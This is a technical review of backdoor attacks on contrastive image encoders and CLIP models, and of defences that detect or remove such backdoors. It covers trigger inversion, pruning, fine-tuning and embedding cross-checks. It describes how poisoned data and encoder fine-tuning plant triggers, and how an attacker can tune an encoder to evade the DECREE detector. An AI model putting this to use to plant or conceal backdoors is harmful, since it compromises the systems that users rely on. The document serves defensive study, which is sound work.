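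### The attacks these methods answered

The dependence on classes made sense for the attacks of the time. Attackers such as Gu and colleagues put false labels in a classifier's training data, which ties the trigger to one class. A natural defense is to look for a class that is unusually easy to reach, then undo the damage by training on triggered images with the right labels.

The I-BAU and CLP papers also tested some attacks that leave every label correct, but all their models were classifiers trained on labeled data.

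Backdoors in encoders came later than those in classifiers. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) present *BadEncoder* as the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning, the family of label-free training methods that includes contrastive learning. They note that earlier attacks had to interfere with how the downstream classifier was trained. Those attacks fail if the user trains that classifier on clean data or doesn't train one. CLIP users can classify images without training a classifier by comparing an image's features with those of a short description of each class.

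BadEncoder instead changes the weights of an encoder that has already been trained. The attacker picks a reference picture, such as a photo of a truck, and fine-tunes the encoder until any image with the trigger gets features similar to the truck's. Another term in the loss keeps the features of clean images close to what they were. If a classifier built on this encoder labels the reference picture as a truck, it will probably label every image with the trigger as a truck too.

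### How poisoned images link a trigger to a class without labels

An attacker who can only add images to the training data has a harder task, because they have no labels to change and no direct control over the features. Li and colleagues studied this kind of attack by training supervised and contrastive models on similarly poisoned data.

They poisoned 1% of the training images. One trigger was a 5×5-pixel patch at a random position. The other was a frequency trigger, which strengthens certain fine wave patterns in the image's colours. They trained ResNet-18 networks either with labels or with one of three contrastive methods. SimCLR uses the InfoNCE loss within each batch, MoCo compares images with a large stored set of negatives, and BYOL uses only positive pairs.

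For both triggers, Li and colleagues poisoned only images that already belonged to the target class. The labels in the supervised version were therefore correct, and the supervised and contrastive models could share the same poisoned images. This makes the comparison fairer, but the supervised attack is not the label-changing kind that Neural Cleanse was designed for. They also trained the supervised models for only 20 epochs, against 500 for the contrastive ones, to give them similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, both kinds scored a little above 80%, well below what a fully trained classifier reaches.

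Suppose the target class is "airplane". In contrastive training, the program makes two views of an airplane image that contains the trigger and pulls their embeddings together. Both views show an airplane and usually the trigger too, so the encoder can match them using either feature, and it learns both. The airplane features keep the triggered airplanes near the clean ones, while the trigger features draw all the triggered images together. If an attacker later adds the trigger to an image of a truck, the encoder places it near the triggered airplanes, which lie among the clean airplanes. A downstream classifier trained only on clean images then classifies the truck as an airplane.

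In supervised training, the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. The loss can be low even if the network represents triggered and clean airplanes differently, as long as both get a high score for "airplane".

The contrastive attack works only if the trigger remains in both views. This may explain why the frequency trigger, which covers the whole image, succeeded more often than the patch, which a random crop can remove. On CIFAR-10, the frequency trigger's attack success rate was 98.3% with SimCLR, 89.1% with MoCo and 61.5% with BYOL, while the patch's was 33.2%, 53.1% and 49.2%, respectively.

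A contrastive trigger must also not be too strong. Li and colleagues varied the width of the patch and measured its ASR:

| Width of the patch in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

With a large patch, the encoder can match the two views using the patch alone. It then stops using the airplane, so the embeddings of triggered images move away from the target class. The frequency trigger's ASR also rose and then fell as its strength increased. In the supervised models, the ASR rose quickly with trigger strength and then stayed near 100%.

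(The ASRs for the 5-pixel patch differ from those in the previous comparison by up to 24 points, so small differences between these attacks mean little.)

Large patches fail in contrastive training even without a defense, so Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger is small should hold at least as well for contrastive patch attacks as for supervised ones.

### Loss curves and overlapping features

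The supervised models also learned the backdoor faster than they learned to classify clean images, with the loss on poisoned images falling to almost zero within a few epochs in some cases. In the contrastive models, the losses on poisoned and clean images fell at about the same pace, because matching two views of a triggered airplane involves learning about airplanes as well as the trigger.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters using Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that runs during training and isolates the images whose loss drops fastest. When it isolated 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it caught 92.8% of the images poisoned with the frequency trigger under supervised training, but only 2.4% under contrastive training. Random selection would have caught 1%.

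They also poisoned the later stage, in which a user fine-tunes the encoder and a classifier on labelled images. They used 50 clean images per class and 50 poisoned ones from the target class. The loss on the poisoned images again fell much faster, so the fast drop seems to come from learning with labels, not from the type of network.

To measure how far the poisoned images mix with the target class, Li and colleagues took 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned images, which they treated as an extra class. They then took a set $D_t$ of 1,000 other clean images from the target class and found the $k$ nearest neighbours of each in feature space. The entanglement ratio of a class $c$ is the share of these neighbours that belong to it:

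$$\mathrm{ER}(c)=\frac{1}{k\,|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\big|\{x'\in\mathcal N_k(x): x'\text{ belongs to } c\}\big|,$$

where $\mathcal N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours of $x$.

In the supervised models, the poisoned images had a ratio similar to any unrelated class, even though they were correctly labeled pictures of the target class. The network had separated them by their trigger. In the contrastive models, their ratio was much higher than that of the non-target classes. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, it was about 31%, roughly the same as for the target class itself, compared with about 1% if all 101 groups were evenly mixed. The pattern held for other network designs and for the patch trigger.

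Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary and trigger features are also intertwined throughout the encoder's layers. They cut off the encoder after different blocks and trained a classifier on the resulting features. Accuracy rose from 64.5% after an early block to 83.1% at the end, while ASR rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. This is weaker evidence than the entanglement ratios, because both kinds of features could improve with depth without depending on each other. They also give no such figures for a supervised model.

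The overlap makes it hard to prune the backdoor without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues removed neurons from the last layer of features, beginning with those least active on clean images. Removing about 240 neurons brought the supervised model's ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive models, ASR and accuracy fell together, and the backdoor disappeared only when almost all the neurons had been removed.

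Overlapping features also occur outside contrastive learning. Zhu and colleagues blame them for the failure of all three methods against SIG, a clean-label attack on supervised classifiers.

They also built two supervised attacks that push the features of triggered images towards those of the target class. BI-BAU reduced the attack success rates from 81.4% to 2.3% and from 92.2% to 9.6%, but clean accuracy fell by more than 17 points each time. An encoder may therefore be hard to repair even with a good replacement for the missing labels.

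### Neural Cleanse on a downstream classifier

Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 classifiers built on encoders trained with SimCLR. They fine-tuned these classifiers on clean data, so any backdoor came from the encoder. The table gives the anomaly index of the target class. Neural Cleanse flags a class only if its index exceeds 2.

| Trigger | Supervised model | Classifier on a contrastive encoder |
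|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1.47 ± 0.54 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
| Patch | 4.57 ± 1.28 | 1.09 ± 0.49 |

Neural Cleanse missed both contrastive backdoors. Li and colleagues write that it detected the supervised ones, but the supervised frequency backdoor scored 1.47, which is also below the threshold. The method missed the frequency trigger under both kinds of training, so the type of trigger explains part of the failure. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch of fixed colours, which is a poor match for a trigger that changes frequencies across the whole image.

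The patch gives clearer evidence that contrastive training makes detection harder, because the index fell from 4.57 to 1.09 even though the poisoned images were the same. Li and colleagues suggest that strong augmentation, the cropping and recolouring that produces the two views, prevents the search from converging on a stable trigger.

The contrastive patch backdoor was also weak. Its ASR with SimCLR was 33.2% in one test and 57.0% in another. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that sends more than 99% of images to the target class. If the attacker's own patch works on only half of them, the search needs a larger change, and the target class is no longer an outlier. The weak backdoor can't be the whole explanation, though, because Neural Cleanse still detected the supervised patch easily when the two clean-label supervised attacks on CIFAR-10 had ASRs of only 31.5% and 66.7%.

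Jia and colleagues had already found in 2021 that Neural Cleanse missed BadEncoder's backdoor in downstream classifiers, with anomaly indices of 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for the everyday objects in STL-10. BadEncoder's ASR on the traffic signs was 99%, so a weak backdoor cannot explain these failures. Its trigger was also a patch, the kind Neural Cleanse handles best.

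A slightly lower threshold would have flagged the index of 1.94. But neither Jia and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report indices for classifiers built on clean encoders, so their results do not show how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause.

### CLP on a contrastive encoder

CLP did better. Li and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 models with the frequency trigger and varied $u$, the number of standard deviations above a layer's mean at which pruning starts. In the contrastive model, values from 2.2 to 3.0 lowered the ASR substantially and reduced accuracy by about 5%, while any value from 1.8 to 6.5 worked in the supervised model.

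The upper ends of these ranges suggest how far the trigger's channels stand out. In the supervised model, CLP could remove the backdoor by pruning only channels more than 6.5 standard deviations above the mean. In the contrastive model, some of the important channels must have been much closer to the rest. This fits the overlap in features, since a channel used for both the trigger and the target class is less likely to stand out.

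A default setting is risky because the contrastive range is so narrow. Zheng and colleagues recommend values from 3 to 4, which are well inside the supervised range, but only 3.0 is also in the contrastive range.

Li and colleagues therefore measured accuracy at many values of $u$, smoothed the curve and chose the point where it bends, $u=2.4$. Pruning at this value reduced the accuracy of a SimCLR encoder with this trigger from 82.1% to 80.4% and its ASR from 98.3% to 14.3%, which is not far above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

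But this procedure needs a downstream classifier and labelled images. A defender without labels could perhaps track how much pruning changes the embeddings of clean images, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

A lower $u$ also removes more healthy channels. If the norms in each layer of a ResNet-18 were normally distributed, about 39 of its 4,800 channels would exceed the threshold by chance at $u=2.4$, compared with about six at $u=3$.

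Li and colleagues also tested CLP on an encoder whose training data had been partly cleaned. They had noticed that triggered images lie near the target class but form a much tighter cluster than the images of any ordinary class. They used this to find and delete about 80% of the poisoned training images, then trained a new encoder on the remaining data. The poisoned images they had missed still produced an ASR of 43.8%. CLP reduced it to 12.6% and lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 79.6%. Someone who has only the finished encoder can't delete poisoned training images, but the result shows that CLP can also work on a weaker contrastive backdoor.

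Both tests used the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues did not report CLP results for the contrastive patch attack or for larger datasets, and did not check whether the pruned channels were the ones that responded to the trigger.

### The missing test of I-BAU

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of I-BAU on a contrastive encoder. Zeng and colleagues tested it only on classifiers, and Li and colleagues did not test it. Zhu and colleagues tried BI-BAU on CLIP but compared it only with CleanCLIP, a defence made for such models. *GARD* (2026) compares its defence for CLIP with four others, but not with I-BAU.

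Zhu and colleagues also tested BI-BAU on a classifier initialized from CLIP's image encoder, but this doesn't fill the gap either. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the whole network on labeled, poisoned CIFAR-10 images, so it came from supervised training rather than from CLIP's contrastive training.

Tests of other supervised defences give some idea of what to expect. Han and colleagues adapted several to encoders with BadEncoder backdoors, gave each defence 2,000 clean images, and then trained downstream classifiers on the repaired encoders. The table shows averages over six combinations of training data and downstream task.

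| Defence | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30% | 97.67% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.17% | 17.54% |
| Fine-pruning | 69.64% | 20.99% |
| NAD | 71.48% | 18.69% |
| ANP | 69.29% | 32.49% |
| MOTH | 59.21% | 24.59% |

These defences all removed most of the backdoor's effect, but they lowered accuracy by 5 to 17 points. Some of the remaining ASR may not come from the backdoor, since Han and colleagues note that a clean classifier sometimes puts 10% to 20% of triggered images in the target class.

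Fine-pruning did much better here than the pruning that Li and colleagues tried. The attacks were different. BadEncoder changes an encoder after its normal training, which may leave the backdoor less mixed with ordinary features than poisoning the data from the start would. Fine-pruning as originally proposed also retrains the network after pruning, whereas Li and colleagues describe only pruning.

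MOTH and ANP are the most relevant to the methods that need labels. MOTH searches for triggers between pairs of classes and unlearns them, much as Neural Cleanse's repair does. It lost the most accuracy. Like I-BAU, ANP looks for a damaging perturbation, but it perturbs neurons instead of images. Its results were the least consistent, with an ASR of 12.43% in one of the six combinations and 75.93% in another.

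## Label-free detection and repair for encoders such as CLIP

CLIP can classify images by comparing them with captions, so a set of captions such as "a photo of a truck" can serve as the classes that Neural Cleanse and I-BAU need. But someone has to choose the captions, and the attacker's target may not be among them.

### Running the older methods on CLIP

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this open vocabulary rules out testing every possible target. A defender can still test a list of candidate targets, but if the backdoor's target is missing from the list, no search aims at it. If the list has many names for similar things, several may have small triggers, which weakens an outlier test that expects only a few.

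In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained three downstream classifiers on one backdoored encoder, whose target was a picture of the digit 1, and ran Neural Cleanse on each. The anomaly index was 2.18 for house numbers, which include the digit 1, but only 1.23 for the everyday objects in STL-10 and 1.49 for traffic signs. Whether Neural Cleanse would flag this encoder therefore depends on which classes the defender tries, and the same problem arises with a list of captions.

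The approach can work when the classes are fixed in advance. *CLIP-Inspector* searches for a trigger for each class of a classifier built on CLIP, picks the most anomalous trigger, and fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled images that contain it. This brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. But *BadCLIP* (2023) reports that, on another backdoored classifier built on CLIP, Neural Cleanse found nothing unusual and CLP could not remove the backdoor while keeping accuracy high.

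CLP needs no captions, but it does need suitable layers. Some CLIP image encoders are ResNets, so CLP can run on their convolutional layers and merge the fixed batch-normalisation values into the weights as usual. Others are transformers, which use layer normalisation instead:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-m(x)}{d(x)}+\beta.$$

Here $m(x)$ and $d(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the features for the current input. If $d(x)$ is 0.5 for one image and 2 for another, the same weights magnify a small change about four times as much for the first image, so there is no single scaling factor to merge into the weights.

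A defender could perhaps leave out $d(x)$, because all features at one position share it and CLP only compares channels within a layer. But a transformer's attention layers also mix information from different parts of the image in proportions that depend on the input. Adapting CLP to transformers would therefore require separate evidence that backdoor channels stand out in them.

### DECREE: one search for the whole encoder

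Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, needs neither classes nor captions. It works because a backdoored encoder gives nearly the same embedding to all images that contain the trigger. In one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between 1,024 different CIFAR-10 images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

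DECREE therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes different images look alike to the encoder. It describes the patch by a mask $m$ and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. If $x'_p$ is image $p$ with the patch and $f$ is the encoder, the search solves

$$\min\;\lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

over batches of $N$ images. (The paper's formula gives the mask the opposite meaning, so that a mask of zero would replace the whole image and trivially solve the problem. This must be a slip.)

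DECREE then divides the norm of the mask by the largest norm an input image can have, and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. For a 32×32 colour image the largest norm is 3,072, so the threshold is about 307. When the attacker's trigger was a white 10×10 square, the recovered mask had an average norm of 114, which gives a ratio of 0.037.

| Step | Neural Cleanse | DECREE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of a search | Move all images into one chosen class | Give all images nearly the same embedding |
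| Number of searches | One per class | One |
| Quantity kept small | L1 norm of the mask | L1 norm of the mask |
| Comparison | Norms for the model's other classes | A fixed threshold of 0.1 |
| Output | Suspected target class and a trigger | A verdict on the encoder and a trigger |

As with Neural Cleanse, only the size of the recovered trigger is informative, because a patch that covers the whole image makes all inputs identical, so even a clean encoder gives them the same output. But Neural Cleanse can compare trigger sizes across classes, while DECREE gets only one size per encoder, so its fixed threshold of 0.1 has to suit every architecture and dataset.

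Feng and colleagues tested the threshold on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones, including some from CLIP. The backdoors targeted either a picture or a set of captions. DECREE wrongly flagged two clean encoders and missed three backdoored ones, so it classified 439 of the 444 correctly. The three it missed were CLIP encoders whose target was the word "one" in various captions. Feng and colleagues suggest that having several target captions spread out the triggered embeddings, and that a slightly higher threshold would have caught these encoders.

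DECREE also needs little data. Its recovered masks were about the same size with 50 unlabelled images as with 1,000, and the images did not have to come from the encoder's training set. A scan took 16 to 20 seconds. Neural Cleanse took about five to ten minutes on the same encoders, plus more than an hour to train a downstream classifier for it to scan.

However, the test encoders were favourable cases. For backdoors with an image as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%. They also tried three other attacks, and DECREE missed two of them, with ratios of about 0.23. One of these had an ASR below 10%, so missing it matters less. The other, CTRL, uses a frequency trigger spread over the whole image, which a small patch cannot imitate. Missing CTRL is more serious because triggers of this kind were the most successful in Li and colleagues'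 contrastive experiments.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder to keep triggered embeddings apart. Feng and colleagues tried this with penalties of increasing strength. A moderate penalty raised the average ratio from 0.056 to 0.084, still below the threshold, and lowered the ASR from 99.7% to 93.6%. A stronger penalty raised the ratio to 0.140, which evades detection, but lowered the ASR to 69.9%, which is still dangerous. They conclude that evading DECREE while keeping a high ASR is difficult.

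### CleanCLIP: fine-tuning on clean image-text pairs

DECREE leaves the encoder as it is. The best-known repair for CLIP comes from Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*. It doesn't look for a trigger. Instead, it fine-tunes both encoders on clean pictures with captions, using the loss

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SS}}.$$

The first term is CLIP's usual loss, which matches pictures with their captions. The second matches each picture with an altered copy of itself, and each caption with an altered copy of itself, using the other copies in the batch as negatives. Alterations to pictures include strong changes of colour and shape, while captions have a few words changed. Bansal and colleagues reason that a backdoor in CLIP is a false link between a pattern in pictures and a word in captions, so training each encoder on its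 own kind of data, without comparing pictures with captions, should weaken that link.

The CLIP models tested were trained from scratch on three million image-caption pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned with "banana" as the target. The repair used 100,000 clean pairs. Accuracy was measured on ImageNet by comparing each image with a caption for each of the 1,000 classes. Each cell gives ACC / ASR.

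| Attack | Before | CLIP loss only | Second term only | CleanCLIP (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.06% / 99.94% | 18.49% / 99.8% | 13.05% / 0.9% | 18.10% / 10.46% |
| Blended | 18.33% / 99.45% | 17.83% / 99.0% | 11.09% / 0.5% | 18.14% / 9.8% |
| *WaNet* | 18.83% / 99.17% | 17.87% / 98.0% | 12.79% / 0.02% | 18.69% / 0.1% |
| Clean-label | 19.33% / 83.58% | 18.43% / 70.12% | 13.43% / 0.9% | 18.99% / 11.08% |

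The second term removes the backdoor but harms the match between pictures and captions, which the first term preserves. Using both lowers accuracy by less than one point. An ASR of 10% is a worse result here than on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among 10 classes would also give 10%. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would give 0.1%, so the backdoor still works on about one image in ten.

Removing patch triggers required the most data. With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the ASR for BadNets was still 50.3%, while the ASR for WaNet stayed below 0.2% even with 10,000. Bansal and colleagues also used fine-tuning to plant a BadNets backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. CleanCLIP reduced the ASR from 94.6% to 17% with 250,000 clean pairs, and accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

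Removing the backdoor was much easier with labels. Fine-tuning the poisoned image encoder as an ordinary classifier, on 50 labelled images for each ImageNet class, reduced the ASR to at most 0.17%. However, the learning rate was ten times higher than for CleanCLIP, which may explain some of the difference.

### Triggers that CleanCLIP misses

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, suspected that CleanCLIP works mainly on triggers that resemble the image augmentations it uses. The BadNets and blended triggers in earlier CLIP studies were random noise, and they point out that the augmentations probably include similar noise. So they used stripes, faint triangles and the word "Watermarked" as triggers instead.

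CleanCLIP did much worse on these. On a ResNet-50 CLIP, the ASR after CleanCLIP was 14.5% for a noise patch but 62.3% for a striped one. Giving more weight to CleanCLIP's second term barely changed the ASR for the striped patch. When Singh and colleagues added stripes to the alterations, CleanCLIP removed a blended striped trigger but still failed to remove the text trigger. This is good evidence for their explanation. CleanCLIP seems to be partly a form of unlearning, in which the alterations are guesses at the trigger.

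Their own method, PAR (Perturb and Recover), uses no such guesses. It pushes both encoders away from their poisoned state while training them to match clean pictures with captions. For each encoder, let $S$ be the average squared distance between its current embedding of a clean input and the poisoned model's embedding of the same input. Increasing $S$ lowers the training loss until $S$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, after which only the usual CLIP loss remains. Unlike I-BAU, PAR changes the encoders without perturbing images to find a weakness.

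The push leaves the new embeddings almost unrelated to the old ones, so anyone with a downstream classifier trained on the old embeddings would have to retrain it. Embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Singh and colleagues use $\tau=2.15$, which corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08 between old and new embeddings.

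However, a large distance doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. If both encoders reversed the sign of every embedding, $S$ would reach its maximum of 4, but every similarity between a picture and a caption would stay the same, including that between a triggered picture and "banana". PAR depends on fine-tuning not reaching such a solution.

The results suggest it usually doesn't. The table covers CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 250,000 clean pairs, and each cell gives ACC / ASR. The last attack, dual-embedding BadCLIP, is specific to CLIP and is not the BadCLIP attack mentioned earlier.

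| Trigger | Before | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 57.5% / 99.2% | 53.0% / 14.5% | 53.3% / 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 57.6% / 99.8% | 53.0% / 62.3% | 53.0% / 42.4% |
| Blended noise | 57.7% / 99.4% | 53.4% / 19.5% | 53.6% / 0.0% |
| Blended stripes | 57.6% / 95.6% | 53.1% / 61.8% | 53.5% / 0.1% |
| Blended triangles | 57.4% / 85.7% | 52.9% / 48.7% | 52.9% / 10.3% |
| Blended text | 56.9% / 95.6% | 53.3% / 42.4% | 53.4% / 18.1% |
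| *WaNet* | 57.7% / 99.2% | 52.9% / 0.0% | 54.4% / 0.0% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 58.6% / 98.8% | 53.8% / 40.1% | 53.4% / 30.4% |

PAR matches or beats CleanCLIP on every trigger at about the same accuracy, but the striped patch still works on 42.4% of images. A larger $\tau$ lowers the ASR further but also reduces accuracy. Singh and colleagues chose $\tau$ so that PAR's accuracy on the striped patch would match CleanCLIP's.

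PAR also worked with synthetic images and captions, which are easier to get than 250,000 trustworthy real pairs. On a transformer CLIP with the striped patch, 500,000 synthetic pairs reduced the ASR to 3.7%, compared with 50.1% for 250,000 real pairs. But accuracy fell further, from 59.8% before the repair to 48.0% with synthetic pairs, compared with 54.4% with real ones.

*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) also pushes features away from their original values. It trains a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, on only a few clean images, but these images need labels because the method uses a cross-entropy loss.

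### CleanerCLIP: captions with changed meanings

Several studies report that CleanCLIP is weak against dual-embedding BadCLIP. *Neural Antidote* (2025) reports that CleanCLIP left an average ASR of 14.6% for older attacks but gave very limited protection against this one. In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to CleanCLIP's caption alterations, which hardly change a caption's meaning, so the link between the trigger and the target caption's meaning can survive.

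CleanerCLIP adds a loss term that pulls a picture towards a positive version of its caption and away from negative versions. The positive version keeps the core of the caption, so "a small dog chases a red ball" might become "dog chases ball". The negative versions replace the adjectives, the verb or the nouns at random, which might give "dog paints ball". The replacements come from lists of 3,000 terms built with WordNet, a database of English words, and ChatGPT. They cover every part of the caption because the defender doesn't know which word the attacker used.

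Xun and colleagues put one of six backdoors into each ResNet-50 CLIP model, then repaired the models with CleanCLIP or CleanerCLIP, using 500,000 clean image-text pairs. For the five older attacks, CleanerCLIP left attack success rates between 0.15% and 12.84%, compared with 0.53% to 13.29% for CleanCLIP. The difference was much larger for dual-embedding BadCLIP, where the attack still succeeded 69.87% of the time after CleanCLIP and 17.85% after CleanerCLIP. That model's accuracy fell from 58.77% to 52.61% with CleanCLIP and to 51.29% with CleanerCLIP.

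These tests gave the defender two advantages. The clean pairs came from the same 500,000 that the attacker had partly poisoned, so they matched the attack's data unusually well. Xun and colleagues also rewrote 1,000 captions per round for the older attacks but 3,000 for BadCLIP, and a real defender wouldn't know which attack they faced. That defender could always use 3,000, though, because going from 50 rewritten captions to 3,000 lowered accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. Xun and colleagues did not test triggers hidden in text.

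### InverTune: finding the target, then the trigger

InverTune brings trigger inversion to CLIP. It avoids a separate search for every caption by first looking for the target:

1. Find one perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, and see which class gains the most predictions. In a model with "mushroom" as the target, that class gained about 97 percentage points. The next, "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gained about two.
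2. Search for a mask and pattern that move images towards the target caption and away from the others. Extra terms keep the mask small, the picture similar to the original, and its embedding from moving too far.
3. Find the layers and neurons that react most to this recovered trigger, and fine-tune only those neurons so that they respond alike with and without it. Another term keeps the similarities between clean pictures and captions as they were.

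The first step resembles I-BAU's search, and the second resembles Neural Cleanse's. Sun and colleagues tested whether the second step was necessary by using the perturbation from the first step as the trigger in the third. This left an average ASR of 53.2% over six attacks, compared with 0.13% when they used the trigger recovered in the second step. The perturbation exploited the backdoor well enough to reveal the target, but it produced different embeddings from the real trigger. This suggests that a damaging perturbation may be a poor substitute for the trigger in CLIP, though it doesn't test I-BAU itself, which repeats its search after every weight update.

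InverTune needs 50,000 images, a tenth of what Sun and colleagues gave the competing methods, and its final step uses only 64. The table shows their results for dual-embedding BadCLIP on one ResNet and two transformer encoders, with ACC / ASR in each cell.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.32% / 98.36% | 66.78% / 99.90% | 60.97% / 99.23% |
| CleanCLIP | 54.18% / 75.17% | 61.91% / 80.33% | 53.16% / 79.36% |
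| CleanerCLIP | 51.74% / 21.16% | 58.81% / 31.17% | 53.64% / 64.60% |
| PAR | 50.95% / 17.78% | 57.98% / 18.14% | 50.82% / 76.37% |
| InverTune | 55.25% / 0.49% | 59.80% / 0.09% | 54.83% / 0.17% |

InverTune is far ahead, but the results for its rivals vary between studies. Singh and colleagues also tested this attack on ViT-B/32 and measured an ASR of 18.2% after PAR and 19.6% after CleanCLIP, compared with more than 76% for both here. The studies trained their backdoored models differently, so both sets of results may be correct, but InverTune's lead may not hold in other setups.

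InverTune also doesn't fully solve the open-vocabulary problem. Its first step counts predictions over a list of classes, and all four targets in the tests (mushroom, banana, lemon and ski) are ImageNet classes. If the attacker had chosen a phrase outside the list, the first step could at best have found a related class. The second step might still have recovered a useful trigger, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

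### The Platonic Defense: checking against other encoders

Chen and colleagues' Platonic Defense, published in June 2026, checks each embedding from the suspect encoder and leaves the encoder itself unchanged. It relies on the fact that large encoders tend to place the same pairs of images close together, even when their designs and training differ. If a picture of a ship carries a trigger for "truck", the suspect encoder places it near trucks, while encoders without the backdoor still place it near ships.

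The defender needs trusted encoders. Chen and colleagues used two public ones, DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2. They trained a network on clean ImageNet pictures to tell whether the suspect encoder's embedding and the trusted embeddings come from the same picture. Mismatched examples are made by combining embeddings from different pictures, so the training needs no labels or triggers. At test time, a poor match suggests a backdoor.

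Chen and colleagues train a second network to repair embeddings. They add random noise to the suspect encoder's embedding of a clean picture, and the network learns to restore the original using the trusted embeddings. When a trigger has corrupted an embedding, the network moves it towards one that is consistent with the trusted embeddings. The defender needs only the suspect encoder's outputs, not its weights.

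Repairing the embeddings reduced the average ASR from 99.18% to 3.43% across seven attacks on encoders trained only on images. The share of triggered images classified correctly rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and accuracy on clean images was 77.47%, slightly higher than before. For two attacks on CLIP, the average ASR fell to zero, and accuracy was 54.80% on triggered images and 64.03% on clean ones. The attacks included frequency triggers and dual-embedding BadCLIP. The method makes no assumption about a trigger's size or shape, which may explain why it worked on such different attacks.

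Chen and colleagues also prove that the expected gap in score between matched and mismatched embeddings is at least as large as the information that the suspect and trusted encoders share about an image. The proof assumes an ideal scoring function and treats a mismatch as the embedding of another image chosen at random. A backdoor instead sends every triggered image to the same region, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

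Much of the recovered accuracy must come from the trusted encoders, because the trigger has largely erased the true class from the suspect embedding. Someone with two good encoders they trust might use one of those instead. The defence makes more sense for a user whose other software already depends on the suspect encoder's embeddings, but that user must run the extra encoders and several steps of the repair network for every image.

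The results also depend on which encoders the user trusts. In a harder test with four reference encoders, Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had put backdoors in some of them as well. A single compromised encoder did little harm in three of the four cases, and the ASR stayed at zero. But when that encoder was SigLIP2, the ASR rose to 25.7% and clean accuracy fell from 62.5% to 32.7%. With both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 compromised, the ASR was 70.3%, and with all four compromised it was 100%.
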